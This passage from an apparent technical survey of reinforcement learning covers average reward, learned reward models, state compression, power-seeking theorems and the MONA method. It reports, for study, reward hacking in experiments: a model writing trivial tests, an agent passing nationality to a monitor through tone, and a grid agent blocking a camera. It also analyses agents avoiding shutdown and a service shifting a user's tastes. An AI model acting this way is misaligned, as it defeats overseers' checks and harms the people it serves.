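The absence of γ matters most when time steps are short. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour compounds to about 10⁻⁷⁷ per year. A firm using this discount factor to set prices would effectively ignore next year's profits. His simulated firms instead maximize average profit and can settle on collusive prices within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning in earlier work. His algorithm also uses neural networks and continuous prices, so the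 speed can't be attributed to average reward alone.

Average reward is also used for exploration. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) use it to get an agent to visit all states and actions as evenly as possible. They avoid a discounted objective because it would even out the discounted visits, which neglects places that take longer than the effective horizon to reach. So far they have tested the method only on small grids with known transitions.

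Reward centring is a compromise that keeps γ. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward and then apply an ordinary discounted method. In a continuing task this doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every value by the same amount, but it can make learning much easier. Under "always long" at γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 132.0, 133.3 and 134.7. A learner that starts from zero has to raise its estimates to about 133 in every state before it can get the small differences right. After centring, the values are about −1.34, 0.00 and 1.34. At γ = 0.999 the uncentred values would be ten times higher, while the centred ones would hardly change.

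If the agent learns about the policy it is following, it can estimate ĝ with a running average of its rewards. If it explores with one policy while learning about another, that average measures the wrong policy's rewards, and the agent can use δ to adjust ĝ instead. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that this second form of centring improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested. In the simulated robot tasks, reward per step improved by an average of 10.76%.

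Centring rewards makes a high γ more practical, but the agent still maximizes discounted reward. In a task that ends, subtracting a constant from every reward would change the goal, because it would penalize or reward the agent for taking longer.

### How much data average-reward learning needs

Recent theory shows that long horizons remain difficult without γ, because the amount of data needed for learning still depends on how long an action's effects last in the environment. One measure of this is the span, the difference between the highest and lowest bias under an optimal policy. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 per step now and 2 per step after a wait of D steps, an agent about to start the wait collects 2D less reward than one that has finished it, so the span grows in proportion to the wait.

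Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, analyse a simple form of Q-learning in which the discount factor follows a schedule during training, although the goal is average reward. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. To estimate the best gain to within ε, the method needs at most about

(number of states) × (number of actions) × (span/ε)³

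samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error or doubling the span therefore multiplies the bound by eight. To find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best, the exponent in their bound is 5, so halving the error multiplies it by 32.

These are upper bounds, so Q-learning may need fewer samples. Earlier work had proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm for finding a policy needs at least about span/ε² samples per state and action. A more complicated method from 2025 comes close, with (span/ε)². Q-learning is simpler, but its proven bounds are still higher. If M agents share the work, each needs about 1/M of the samples.

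Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, study methods that improve a policy gradually by making actions that look better more likely in each round. They measure difficulty by the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the agent's state no longer depends on where it started. The best earlier bound on the number of samples needed grew with the number of states times the number of actions times the cube of the mixing time. In their bound, the number of actions multiplies only the square of the mixing time, and they prove that the part of the algorithm that estimates action values can't do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If the action values are a weighted sum of d known features, d replaces the number of states in the bound, which helps when there are many states.

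Theorists can't derive guarantees for average reward by taking results for discounted reward and letting γ approach 1. Dividing a discounted error by the effective horizon gives an error per step. But the error bounds for discounted methods often grow with the square of the effective horizon or faster, up to the fifth power, so the bound per step still goes to infinity.

Their results require every policy to visit every state and never settle into a fixed cycle. Even the round trip doesn't meet these requirements, because "always short" never visits the middle states and "always long" returns home exactly every third step. Jiao and colleagues use a much weaker condition, requiring only that the agent be able to move between all the states that matter in the long run.

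## Learned reward models and value-based compression

In the methods described so far, the designer supplied a reward for every step. For many tasks nobody can write down such a reward, but people can recognise good behaviour, so designers learn the reward from people's judgements. A reward learned this way can mix up reward and value. An agent may also learn a model of its environment. In a complex environment this model has to leave out most details, and some of them may matter once the reward changes.

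### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People see two short segments of behaviour, h and h′, and pick the better one. The designer assumes the logistic model of noisy comparisons introduced earlier, here without discounting:

P(h over h′) = σ(total r̂ in h − total r̂ in h′), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

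Here r̂ is the reward model, usually a neural network. Fitting means adjusting r̂ until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices that people made, or equivalently until it minimizes

Loss(r̂) = −(1/N) Σ log P(the choice the person made)

where the sum runs over all N comparisons.

If all segments are equally long, adding the same number to every step's reward changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons cannot determine that number. As with reward centring, adding a constant is harmless in a continuing task but not in one that ends.

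### What people judge when they compare segments

The formula assumes that people look only at the reward inside a segment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, question this with the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

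Researchers have proposed two other descriptions of how people judge segments. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people also count the value of the state in which a segment ends. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people judge how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones. When transitions are deterministic, this amounts to adding up the advantages of the actions.

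The round trip shows how much the three descriptions differ. Here each segment is one step, and value means the bias under "always long", which was −4/3 at home, 0 in the first middle state and 4/3 in the second.

| Segment | Reward inside | Reward plus value at the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Long trip, first step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long trip, second step | 0 | 4/3 | 0 |
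| Long trip, last step | 4 | 8/3 | 0 |

By the logistic formula, someone who looks only at the reward within each option picks the short trip over the first step of the long trip in 73% of comparisons. Someone who also considers where the steps lead picks the long trip's first step in 58%. Someone who judges decisions does the same, but rates the three steps of the long trip equally because each is the right decision.

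The usual fitting method treats all these judgements as being about reward, so if people judge decisions, the reward it learns is the advantage. Over the long run, a policy's average advantage is its gain minus the best possible gain. This difference is −1/3 for "always short" and 0 for "always long", so the policies keep the same ranking as they had by gain.

Small errors can spoil this result in tasks that end. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues' *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024) found that agents did poorly in several such tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. For example, suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. From a state worth 0.5, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and the step back has one of about −0.01. If the learned rewards for these two steps are each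 0.01 too high, the agent can collect reward forever by pacing back and forth, while walking on to the goal earns nothing more.

If people judge segments by where they lead, the fitted reward is the true reward plus value. A policy's average learned reward is then its gain plus the average value of the states it enters. The value term favours states close to a reward, whether or not the agent collects it. This does no harm in the round trip, because the agent can't reach the middle states without finishing the trip.

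### When the reward model pays for a means

Marklund and colleagues construct an environment where confusing reward with value leads to the worst possible behaviour. They take people to prefer whichever policy has the higher average reward, so value again means bias. The environment has three states, which one can picture as the work of a sales agent:

- Searching earns 0. At each step, the agent finds a client with probability ε and then starts to negotiate.
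- Negotiating costs 1 per step. The agent can continue negotiating for as long as it likes, or sign at the next step.
- Signing earns M, and the agent then returns to searching.

A learned reward r̂ confuses reward and value to degree β if, apart from its zero and unit, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy signs as soon as it can and earns about 1.12 per step. An agent that negotiates forever earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible. The table sets the value of searching to 0.

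| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward, β = 10% | Learned reward, β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiating | −1 | 16.76 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Signing | 20 | 18.88 | 19.89 | 19.83 |

At 10% confusion, signing whenever possible has an average learned reward of 1.22, compared with 0.78 for endless negotiation, so the agent still signs. At 15%, the averages are 1.26 for signing and 1.66 for negotiation, so the agent negotiates forever. The agent switches at about 12.6%.

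The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that for any fixed degree of confusion β, however small, every policy that maximizes the learned reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof works whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For 1% confusion, a chance ε below 1 in 300 and a reward M above 90,000 are enough.

These conditions are stricter than necessary. An agent that keeps negotiating collects a learned reward of roughly βM − 1 per step, and one that signs collects roughly εM, so the switch happens when β is near ε + 1/M. If a sale pays M = 1,000 and the agent finds a client once in 1,000 steps of searching (ε = 0.001), a confusion rate β of about 0.2% is enough to cause the switch.

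Marklund and colleagues point to two properties of the environment. The state with the high reward is hard to revisit, and the agent can stay in a state with high value but low reward. The round trip lacks the second property, so the long trips still rank highest even under complete confusion.

Ordinary data can produce complete confusion. Suppose people compare pairs of single transitions from the same state and judge them by where they lead. The starting state is the same on both sides, so only the difference in value between the two next states affects the choice. In the usual fit, only the rewards of those states can account for this difference. With unlimited data that connect all the states, the learned reward therefore equals the value function plus a constant. (This requires the fitted total to include the last state's reward, and the paper's notation is inconsistent about whether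 it does.) In the sales example with ε = 1/15, any payment above about 1.08 then makes the agent negotiate forever.

Longer segments should reduce the confusion, because they contain more rewards but still only one final value. They do not remove it, and the theorem suggests that the confusion that remains may be enough.

A real example comes from Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of completing the level, which would have ended the game.

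Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion briefly at first and then for longer periods. A reward model trained on comparisons of transcripts might assign reward to each brief success. A cured patient stops coming, so the system would collect more learned reward by repeating the easy exercise than by finishing the treatment.

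The evidence for this mechanism is stronger than the evidence for how common the problem is. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The obvious remedy is to fit a formula that includes the value at the end of a segment, but that value depends on what the person expects to happen next. The designer must therefore also learn the person's beliefs, which may be wrong.

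### Models that keep only what value needs

To plan, an agent needs a model of its environment's rewards and transition probabilities. A perfect copy of the environment would include many details that don't affect any decision. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes a weaker requirement based on the Bellman equation. The right-hand side of that equation can be computed for any policy with any function v of the state in place of the value function. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if this calculation gives the same result in the model as in the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

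If the sets include every policy and every function, only the true expected rewards and transition probabilities pass this test. Setting v to 0 everywhere isolates the rewards, and setting it to 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere isolates the probability of moving to that state. Smaller sets let more models pass. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al., 2021) requires only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value function. The paper argues that MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Atari games, trains its model in approximately this way. MuZero's model does not have to predict future positions or screens.

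A model can pass the test and still be wrong about what an action does. Suppose an agent starts by choosing to gamble or play safe, and gets no reward for that step. Gambling leads with equal probability to a rich state, which gives a reward of 2 at every step, or a poor state, which gives 0. Playing safe leads to a steady state, which gives 1. At γ = 0.9 the rich, poor and steady states have values of 20, 0 and 10, so both actions have a value of 9. A model in which gambling always leads to the steady state therefore gives every policy the correct value in every state.

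Suppose the rich state's reward rises to 3. Gambling is then worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, but the model still values it at 9, even if someone enters the new reward correctly, because nothing in the model connects gambling to the rich state. The successor representation would still give 13.5. Even with the old rewards, the model would be a problem for a risk-averse designer, because it replaces a gamble with a certain outcome.

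A designer can reduce this risk by requiring correct values under several reward functions, though this requires a larger model. The shortcut above would fail if the model had to distinguish the steady state from the rich one under a second reward.

### Bits kept and value lost

Rate-distortion theory measures the trade-off between the size of a summary and the loss from using it. Claude Shannon developed it for sending messages over limited channels. Its unit of information is the bit, the amount needed to learn the result of a fair coin toss. Learning which of n equally likely possibilities is true takes log₂ n bits.

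Let X be what is true and X̂ the summary. The information that the summary carries, I(X; X̂), is the uncertainty about X beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains once X̂ is known. A distortion function d(X, X̂) gives the loss from relying on the summary. The rate-distortion function is the smallest amount of information that keeps the average loss within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all summaries with average d(X, X̂) ≤ D

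When a compressed state is used to make decisions, lost reward is a natural measure of distortion. The hospital robot from earlier earns 1 for keeping left in corridor A and 1.2 for keeping right in corridor B. Knowing the corridor takes one bit per step and lets the robot earn 1.1 on average. If its state merges the two corridors, it saves that bit but earns at most 0.6 on average, by always keeping right. At γ = 0.9, this lowers its average value from 11 to 6, a loss of 5.

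A summary can also carry a fraction of a bit, for example if the camera sometimes mislabels the corridor. To keep the numbers simple, let the correct side earn 1 in both corridors.

| Bits per step | Correct choices | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0.19 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 10.0 |

The first fifth of a bit brings half of the possible improvement, and the last half bit adds only 1.1.

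In this version both corridors have an optimal value of 10, but merging them halves the reward the robot earns. An algorithm that decides which states to merge therefore has to compare the values of the actions in each state, not just the states' optimal values.

### Deciding what to learn

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply this theory to an agent that doesn't yet know its environment. The quantity to compress is now the whole environment, about which the agent has probabilistic beliefs. The distortion between the true environment and a simpler one is the largest squared difference between their optimal action values. Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

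- It calculates the random rule for replacing environments with simpler ones that needs the least information, subject to the limit D on average distortion.
- It draws a possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and uses the rule to replace it with a simpler one.
- It follows the best policy for the simpler environment during the episode and updates the agent's beliefs with the results.

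The performance guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. For K episodes of H steps, the expected regret is at most

√(Γ × K × R(D)) + c × K × H × √D

where c is a constant and Γ limits the squared regret per unit of information gained. The square-root term is the cost of learning, which depends on the information needed for a good enough model, not on the complexity of the entire environment. The other term is the permanent cost of settling for such a model.

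Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the loss from learning but quadruples the permanent loss. An agent that will run for a long time should therefore choose a smaller D and learn more detail. The guarantee does not cover computing time, and finding the best compression of all possible environments before every episode would take an enormous amount of it.

### How much merging states can cost

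Merging states, also known as state aggregation, is the simplest way to compress an environment. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, study when the smaller model still gives exact values. Each merged state stands for a fixed mixture of original states. Suppose the following two procedures always give the same probabilities over the original states:

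- take a step in the small model, then replace the merged state with its mixture;
- replace the merged state with its mixture, then take a step in the original environment.

If the merged rewards are also averages over the mixtures, the value of each merged state is exactly the average of the original values, with the same weights. This holds for every policy if each transition distribution in the original environment is a weighted sum of the mixtures.

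The hospital robot meets this condition with a single merged state, since the next corridor is always A or B with equal probability. The policy "always left" has a value of 5.5 in A and 4.5 in B. The merged model gives it a reward of 0.5 per step and a value of 5, the average of the two. The merged model also gives the correct average, 11, for the policy that keeps left in A and right in B. One state is therefore enough to evaluate any policy on average, but the robot still has to know which corridor it is in to carry out the better policy.

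Zhao and colleagues also give an error bound for mergers that violate the condition, but its proof assumes the condition, and the bound can fail without it. Suppose an agent always goes through door 1 into room 1, which gives a reward of 1. Door 2 leads to room 2, which gives no reward. Merging the two doors with equal weights, and the two rooms likewise, removes the connection between each door and the room behind it, so the merged model gives the agent an even chance of the reward. At γ = 0.9, the value at the start falls from 0.81 to 0.405, although the error bound is zero.

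Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves a bound that does cover imperfect mergers:

largest value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

The learning error measures how much the agent's current estimates violate the small model's Bellman equation. The abstraction error measures how much the actions in a state differ from their closest matches in the states that stand in for it. Two actions are close if they have similar rewards and lead to states of similar value.

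Suppose keeping left earns the robot 1 in corridor A and 3 in corridor B, and keeping right earns nothing. The true optimal values at γ = 0.9 are 19 and 21. A model that merges the corridors with equal weight gives both a value of 20, an error of 1. The abstraction error is also 1, so if the agent solves the small model exactly, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The bound is ten times the actual error because it allows for an error in the same direction at every step, while here the errors cancel from one step to the next. At γ = 0.99, the bound would be 100 and the actual error would still be 1.

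Rosas uses the bound to decide how much detail an agent needs at each stage of learning. The agent starts with a coarse model and refines it when the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, since further practice with the coarse model would achieve little. His algorithm builds the models by minimizing a weighted sum of the bits kept about states, the bits kept about actions and the average distortion. Raising the weight on distortion makes the model finer.

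He tested this on three standard tasks. In Four Rooms, an agent finds its way through connected rooms; in Taxi, it picks up and delivers a passenger; and in DoorKey, it must fetch a key to open a door. The percentages below are based on the number of bits kept and refer to the first model that gave an optimal policy. Exact merging preserves all the optimal values.

| Task | State–action pairs kept by exact merging | Pairs kept by Rosas's method | States kept | Actions kept |
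|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 95.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| Taxi | 33.3% | 15.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% |
| DoorKey | 20.1% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

Taxi, for example, allows heavy compression of actions because picking up and dropping off matter in only a few situations. But these tasks are small enough to list every state, and applying the method to an unknown environment would require estimating both kinds of error from samples. The bound also limits the error in value and doesn't directly limit the reward lost by following the resulting policy.

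### Describing a policy and describing its values

Rosas's models could be smaller than the exact ones because a policy can remain optimal when the values are wrong. In the last corridor example, the merged model gave the wrong value for both corridors but still led to the best policy, keeping left everywhere. With 1,000 corridors, each with a different, arbitrary reward for keeping left, listing the values would take 1,000 numbers, but the policy could still be written as "keep left".

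An optimal policy can also take more information to describe than the optimal state values. Suppose each of 1,000 corridors gives a reward of 1 for keeping to one side, and a separate coin toss has decided which side in each corridor. The optimal value is 10 everywhere, which takes one number to write down, but the policy takes 1,000 bits. The policy never needs much more description than the optimal action values, because picking the action with the highest value in each state gives an optimal policy.

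In the September 2026 preprint *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou claims a more general advantage for policies. In many practical problems, the best action changes only at a few thresholds. When ordering stock, for example, it may change when the stock falls below a certain level. Pokou argues that describing these boundaries takes far less information than describing the value function, and that the gap grows with the size of the problem.

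The preprint's proofs do not establish this. They assume that moving to a higher state improves higher actions at least as much as lower ones, and also that it improves them at most as much. Together, these assumptions make the difference in value between any two ordered actions the same in all ordered states, so the best action never has to change and there are no thresholds to describe. The preprint also assumes that the complexity of a value function grows, without defining that complexity or deriving its growth. Thresholds do make many policies short to describe, but this argument adds no support for a general law.

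A simpler theorem in the same preprint is sound and useful. The action gap in a state is the difference between the highest and second-highest optimal action values. If every action-value estimate is within ε of the true value, the agent can choose a wrong action only where the gap is at most 2ε, because an error of at most ε in each of two values can change their difference by at most 2ε.

In the round-trip example at γ = 0.9, the action values at home are 11.96 and 11.76, so errors below about 0.098 in each cannot change the choice. Rounding to one decimal place gives 12.0 and 11.8, which still favours the long trip. Rounding to whole numbers gives 12 for both, so the rounded values no longer show which trip is better.

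The required precision also depends on the discount factor:

| γ | Value of the long trip at home | Action gap | Gap as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.96 | 0.196 | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 132.00 | 0.320 | 0.24% |
| 0.999 | 1,332.00 | 0.332 | 0.025% |

As γ approaches 1, the gap between the action values levels off at 1/3 while the values themselves keep growing. Each tenfold increase in the effective horizon adds about one decimal digit, or 3.3 bits, to the precision needed to tell the actions apart. The policy at home can be stored in one bit whatever the horizon. Storing advantages instead avoids the extra digits, because advantages keep only the differences between actions.

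## How the horizon changes what an agent seeks

In several earlier examples, a longer horizon changed the optimal policy for a single reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead compare many reward functions in the same environment. They find that far-sighted agents with very different goals tend to keep their options open. In their model, the agent's reward at each step depends only on its current state.

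### When the discount factor can matter

In some environments, the discount factor γ doesn't affect which choice is best. If an agent can move directly to any of several end states and must then stay there, it should pick the one with the highest reward, whatever the value of γ.

Turner and colleagues determine exactly which deterministic environments are like this. Some reward function makes the optimal action in a state s change with γ if and only if the agent can move from s to two states, x and y, that meet two conditions:

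- From y, the agent can move in one step to a state z that it can't reach in one step from x.
- Either the agent can't move directly from s to z, or it can't move directly from x to x or y.

If x and y led to the same next states, the choice between them would have no later consequences. The second condition excludes unnecessary detours. Suppose x has a higher reward than y, and the agent can stay in x. Going through y to z can then be worthwhile only if the later rewards make up for the low reward in y, and in that case going straight to z is even better.

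Stopping in y can be worthwhile if the agent can't stay in x. Suppose x gives a reward of 1, y and z give 0.9 each, and no reward follows x or z. Then x is better when the discount factor γ is below 1/9, and y followed by z is better when γ is above 1/9. The round trip is a simpler way to meet the conditions, because the agent can reach the second middle state only through the first.

### Power as average optimal value

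Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the optimal value of a state over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the discounted sum of later rewards into a weighted average. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with higher power on average.

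Which state has more power can depend on the horizon. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A lobby opens onto four rooms, which all lead to the same end state. A corridor leads to a single hall, which opens onto three end states. The expected highest of four such numbers is 0.8, and of three it is 0.75, so

POWER(lobby) = 0.8(1 − γ) + 0.5γ
POWER(corridor) = 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.75γ

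The lobby has more power than the corridor when the discount factor γ is below about 0.55, and less when γ is above that. A short-sighted agent benefits from having many options at the next step, while a far-sighted agent benefits from having many places it can end up.

### One end state or three

Suppose an agent chooses between a left door and a right door. The left door leads to a room whose only exit goes to end state A. The right door leads to a room with exits to end states B, C and D. The agent stays in its end state forever and collects the reward there at every step. All rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

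As γ approaches 1, only the end states matter, and the best policy goes to the one with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so the right door is optimal with probability 3/4, whatever the distribution. At lower discount factors, the rewards in the two rooms also count. For uniform rewards the probabilities are:

| γ | Probability that the right door is optimal |
|---|---|
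| Near 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.9% |
| Near 1 | 75% |

The general theorem holds even if the rewards aren't independent. Suppose a reward function makes the left door optimal for a far-sighted agent, for example by assigning 4 to A, 3 to B, 2 to C and 1 to D. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right door optimal. This swap matches each reward function that makes the left door optimal with its own counterpart that makes the right door optimal. So among all rearrangements of the same numbers, at least as many make the right door optimal as the left. In this example, 18 of the 24 rearrangements make the right door optimal.

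This argument requires a symmetry in which the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left. More exactly, some swap of states must turn the discounted visits under each policy that goes left into those under a policy that goes right. For γ below 1, the timing must match too, so the condition would fail if the right-hand room were three steps further away. For average reward, only the states where the agent spends its time in the long run have to match, so the result covers many more environments.

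If being switched off is an end state and the agent could end up in several other states instead, a policy that maximizes average reward avoids shutdown for most ways of rearranging the rewards among states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most rearrangements make staying alive better than being caught at once, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorems don't establish this. They prove instead that at γ = 1, an agent that can stay where it is can't expect any action to increase its power. It can already reach whatever it could reach from the next state, so seeking power in this limit means giving up as few options as possible.

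The action that seeks more power is not always optimal for more reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few very high values can raise it without making the action optimal for more of them. In some environments, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

### What the count of reward functions leaves open

The count gives every rearrangement equal weight, but designers don't assign rewards at random. A designer who wants the agent to end in A can give A the highest reward, and a far-sighted optimal agent will then go left, whatever it would do under the other rearrangements.

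Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. How strongly this reply supports the theorem's relevance depends on the kind of mistakes the designer makes. Mistakes that scatter high rewards over many states are likely to put the highest reward in the larger branch, but if the mistakes are small compared with A's lead, the agent still goes left.

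Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, which arguments about catastrophic risk depend on. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

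For optimal policies, the first two claims differ little, because the reward already includes everything the agent cares about. A scruple against robbery, for example, is a low reward for states that follow a robbery. The third claim differs more, because the example with two doors contains nobody the agent could harm, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

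### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The theorems concern optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal in complex environments. Later work tries to address this limitation. A 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, summarized in *The Veto Variable* (2026), extends the result to a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

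The counting argument doesn't require the agent to be optimal. Suppose a noisily rational agent chooses among the four end states and is more likely to choose those with higher rewards. Swapping two states' rewards swaps the probabilities of choosing them, so on average over all rearrangements the agent still goes right three-quarters of the time. The argument doesn't cover an agent that always goes left out of habit, because changing the rewards doesn't change what that agent does.

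Limited agents may also have less power than the definition implies, because options they will never discover add nothing to what they can achieve. Turner and colleagues give an example with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 0.5. An agent that knows how to reach only the other three end states has 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five has 0.83.

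Turner himself raises a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. As quoted in the reply *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, he argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", rather than expressing how good outcomes are. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

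The reply endorses a narrower claim, that current training methods don't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. It adds that researchers look for methods that produce high reward, and that this pushes trained systems towards behaving like maximizers. One commenter doubts that this pressure is strong enough to make a system care about reward. *The Veto Variable* treats Turner's view as a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones.

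If Turner is right, his theorems don't show what a trained agent will seek. The training horizon would still matter, because γ determines how strongly a later reward reinforces an earlier action. If disabling a camera earns an agent a reward ten steps later, training with γ = 0 does not use that reward to reinforce disabling the camera.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some designers shorten the horizon for this reason. Discounting reasoning tokens required only a γ slightly below 1, whereas Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set γ to 0. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

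immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. It must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

In the round-trip example with γ = 0, the agent would take the short trip, which gives 1 immediately. An overseer who knows about the payment of 4 could give an approval of 1.5 for setting out on the long trip, and the agent would then choose that trip. If approval always equalled the true action value, the agent would behave like a far-sighted one, but the foresight would come from the overseer. The overseer would not approve a route whose purpose they can't see, whether it leads to a fraud or to a discovery.

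Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent, which maximizes only its immediate reward, has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, while an ordinary agent does. The myopic agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the current action.

They tested the method in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards reinforce earlier steps.

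In the programming experiment, a language model first wrote test cases and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial test cases. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

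In the loan test, a language model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered it, yet scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent, which scored about as well as is possible without that information.

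The third test varied the horizon directly. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The second reward makes this worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

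Approval that depends on outcomes restores the incentive that the short horizon had removed. In another version of the loan test, a frozen model completed the task after each rewritten application, and its result served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone.

The method generally yields less measured reward than ordinary training, and it can miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time, and saw it as preparation for much more capable ones.

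The evidence comes from simple settings. Both language-model tests had only two steps, and in the programming test the researchers had told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training could improve it. A short horizon also doesn't remove goals a model has acquired in some other way.

### When the agent can change the reward

So far the reward function has stayed fixed, but a person's preferences can change, and an agent may influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this case, so that the agent's actions can affect the reward function a person uses to judge later actions.

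Suppose a video service has a user who gets a reward of 1 from each documentary and 0 from each gossip video. Watching one gossip video permanently changes the user's tastes, so that each later gossip video gives 3 and each documentary gives 0. The service can show documentaries forever or show gossip from the start.

| Tastes that count | Value of documentaries | Value of gossip | When changing the user's tastes is optimal |
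|---|---|---|---|
| Those at each moment | 1/(1 − γ) | 3γ/(1 − γ) | γ above 1/3 |
| The original ones | 1/(1 − γ) | 0 | Never |
| The final ones | 1/(1 − γ) | 3/(1 − γ) | Always |

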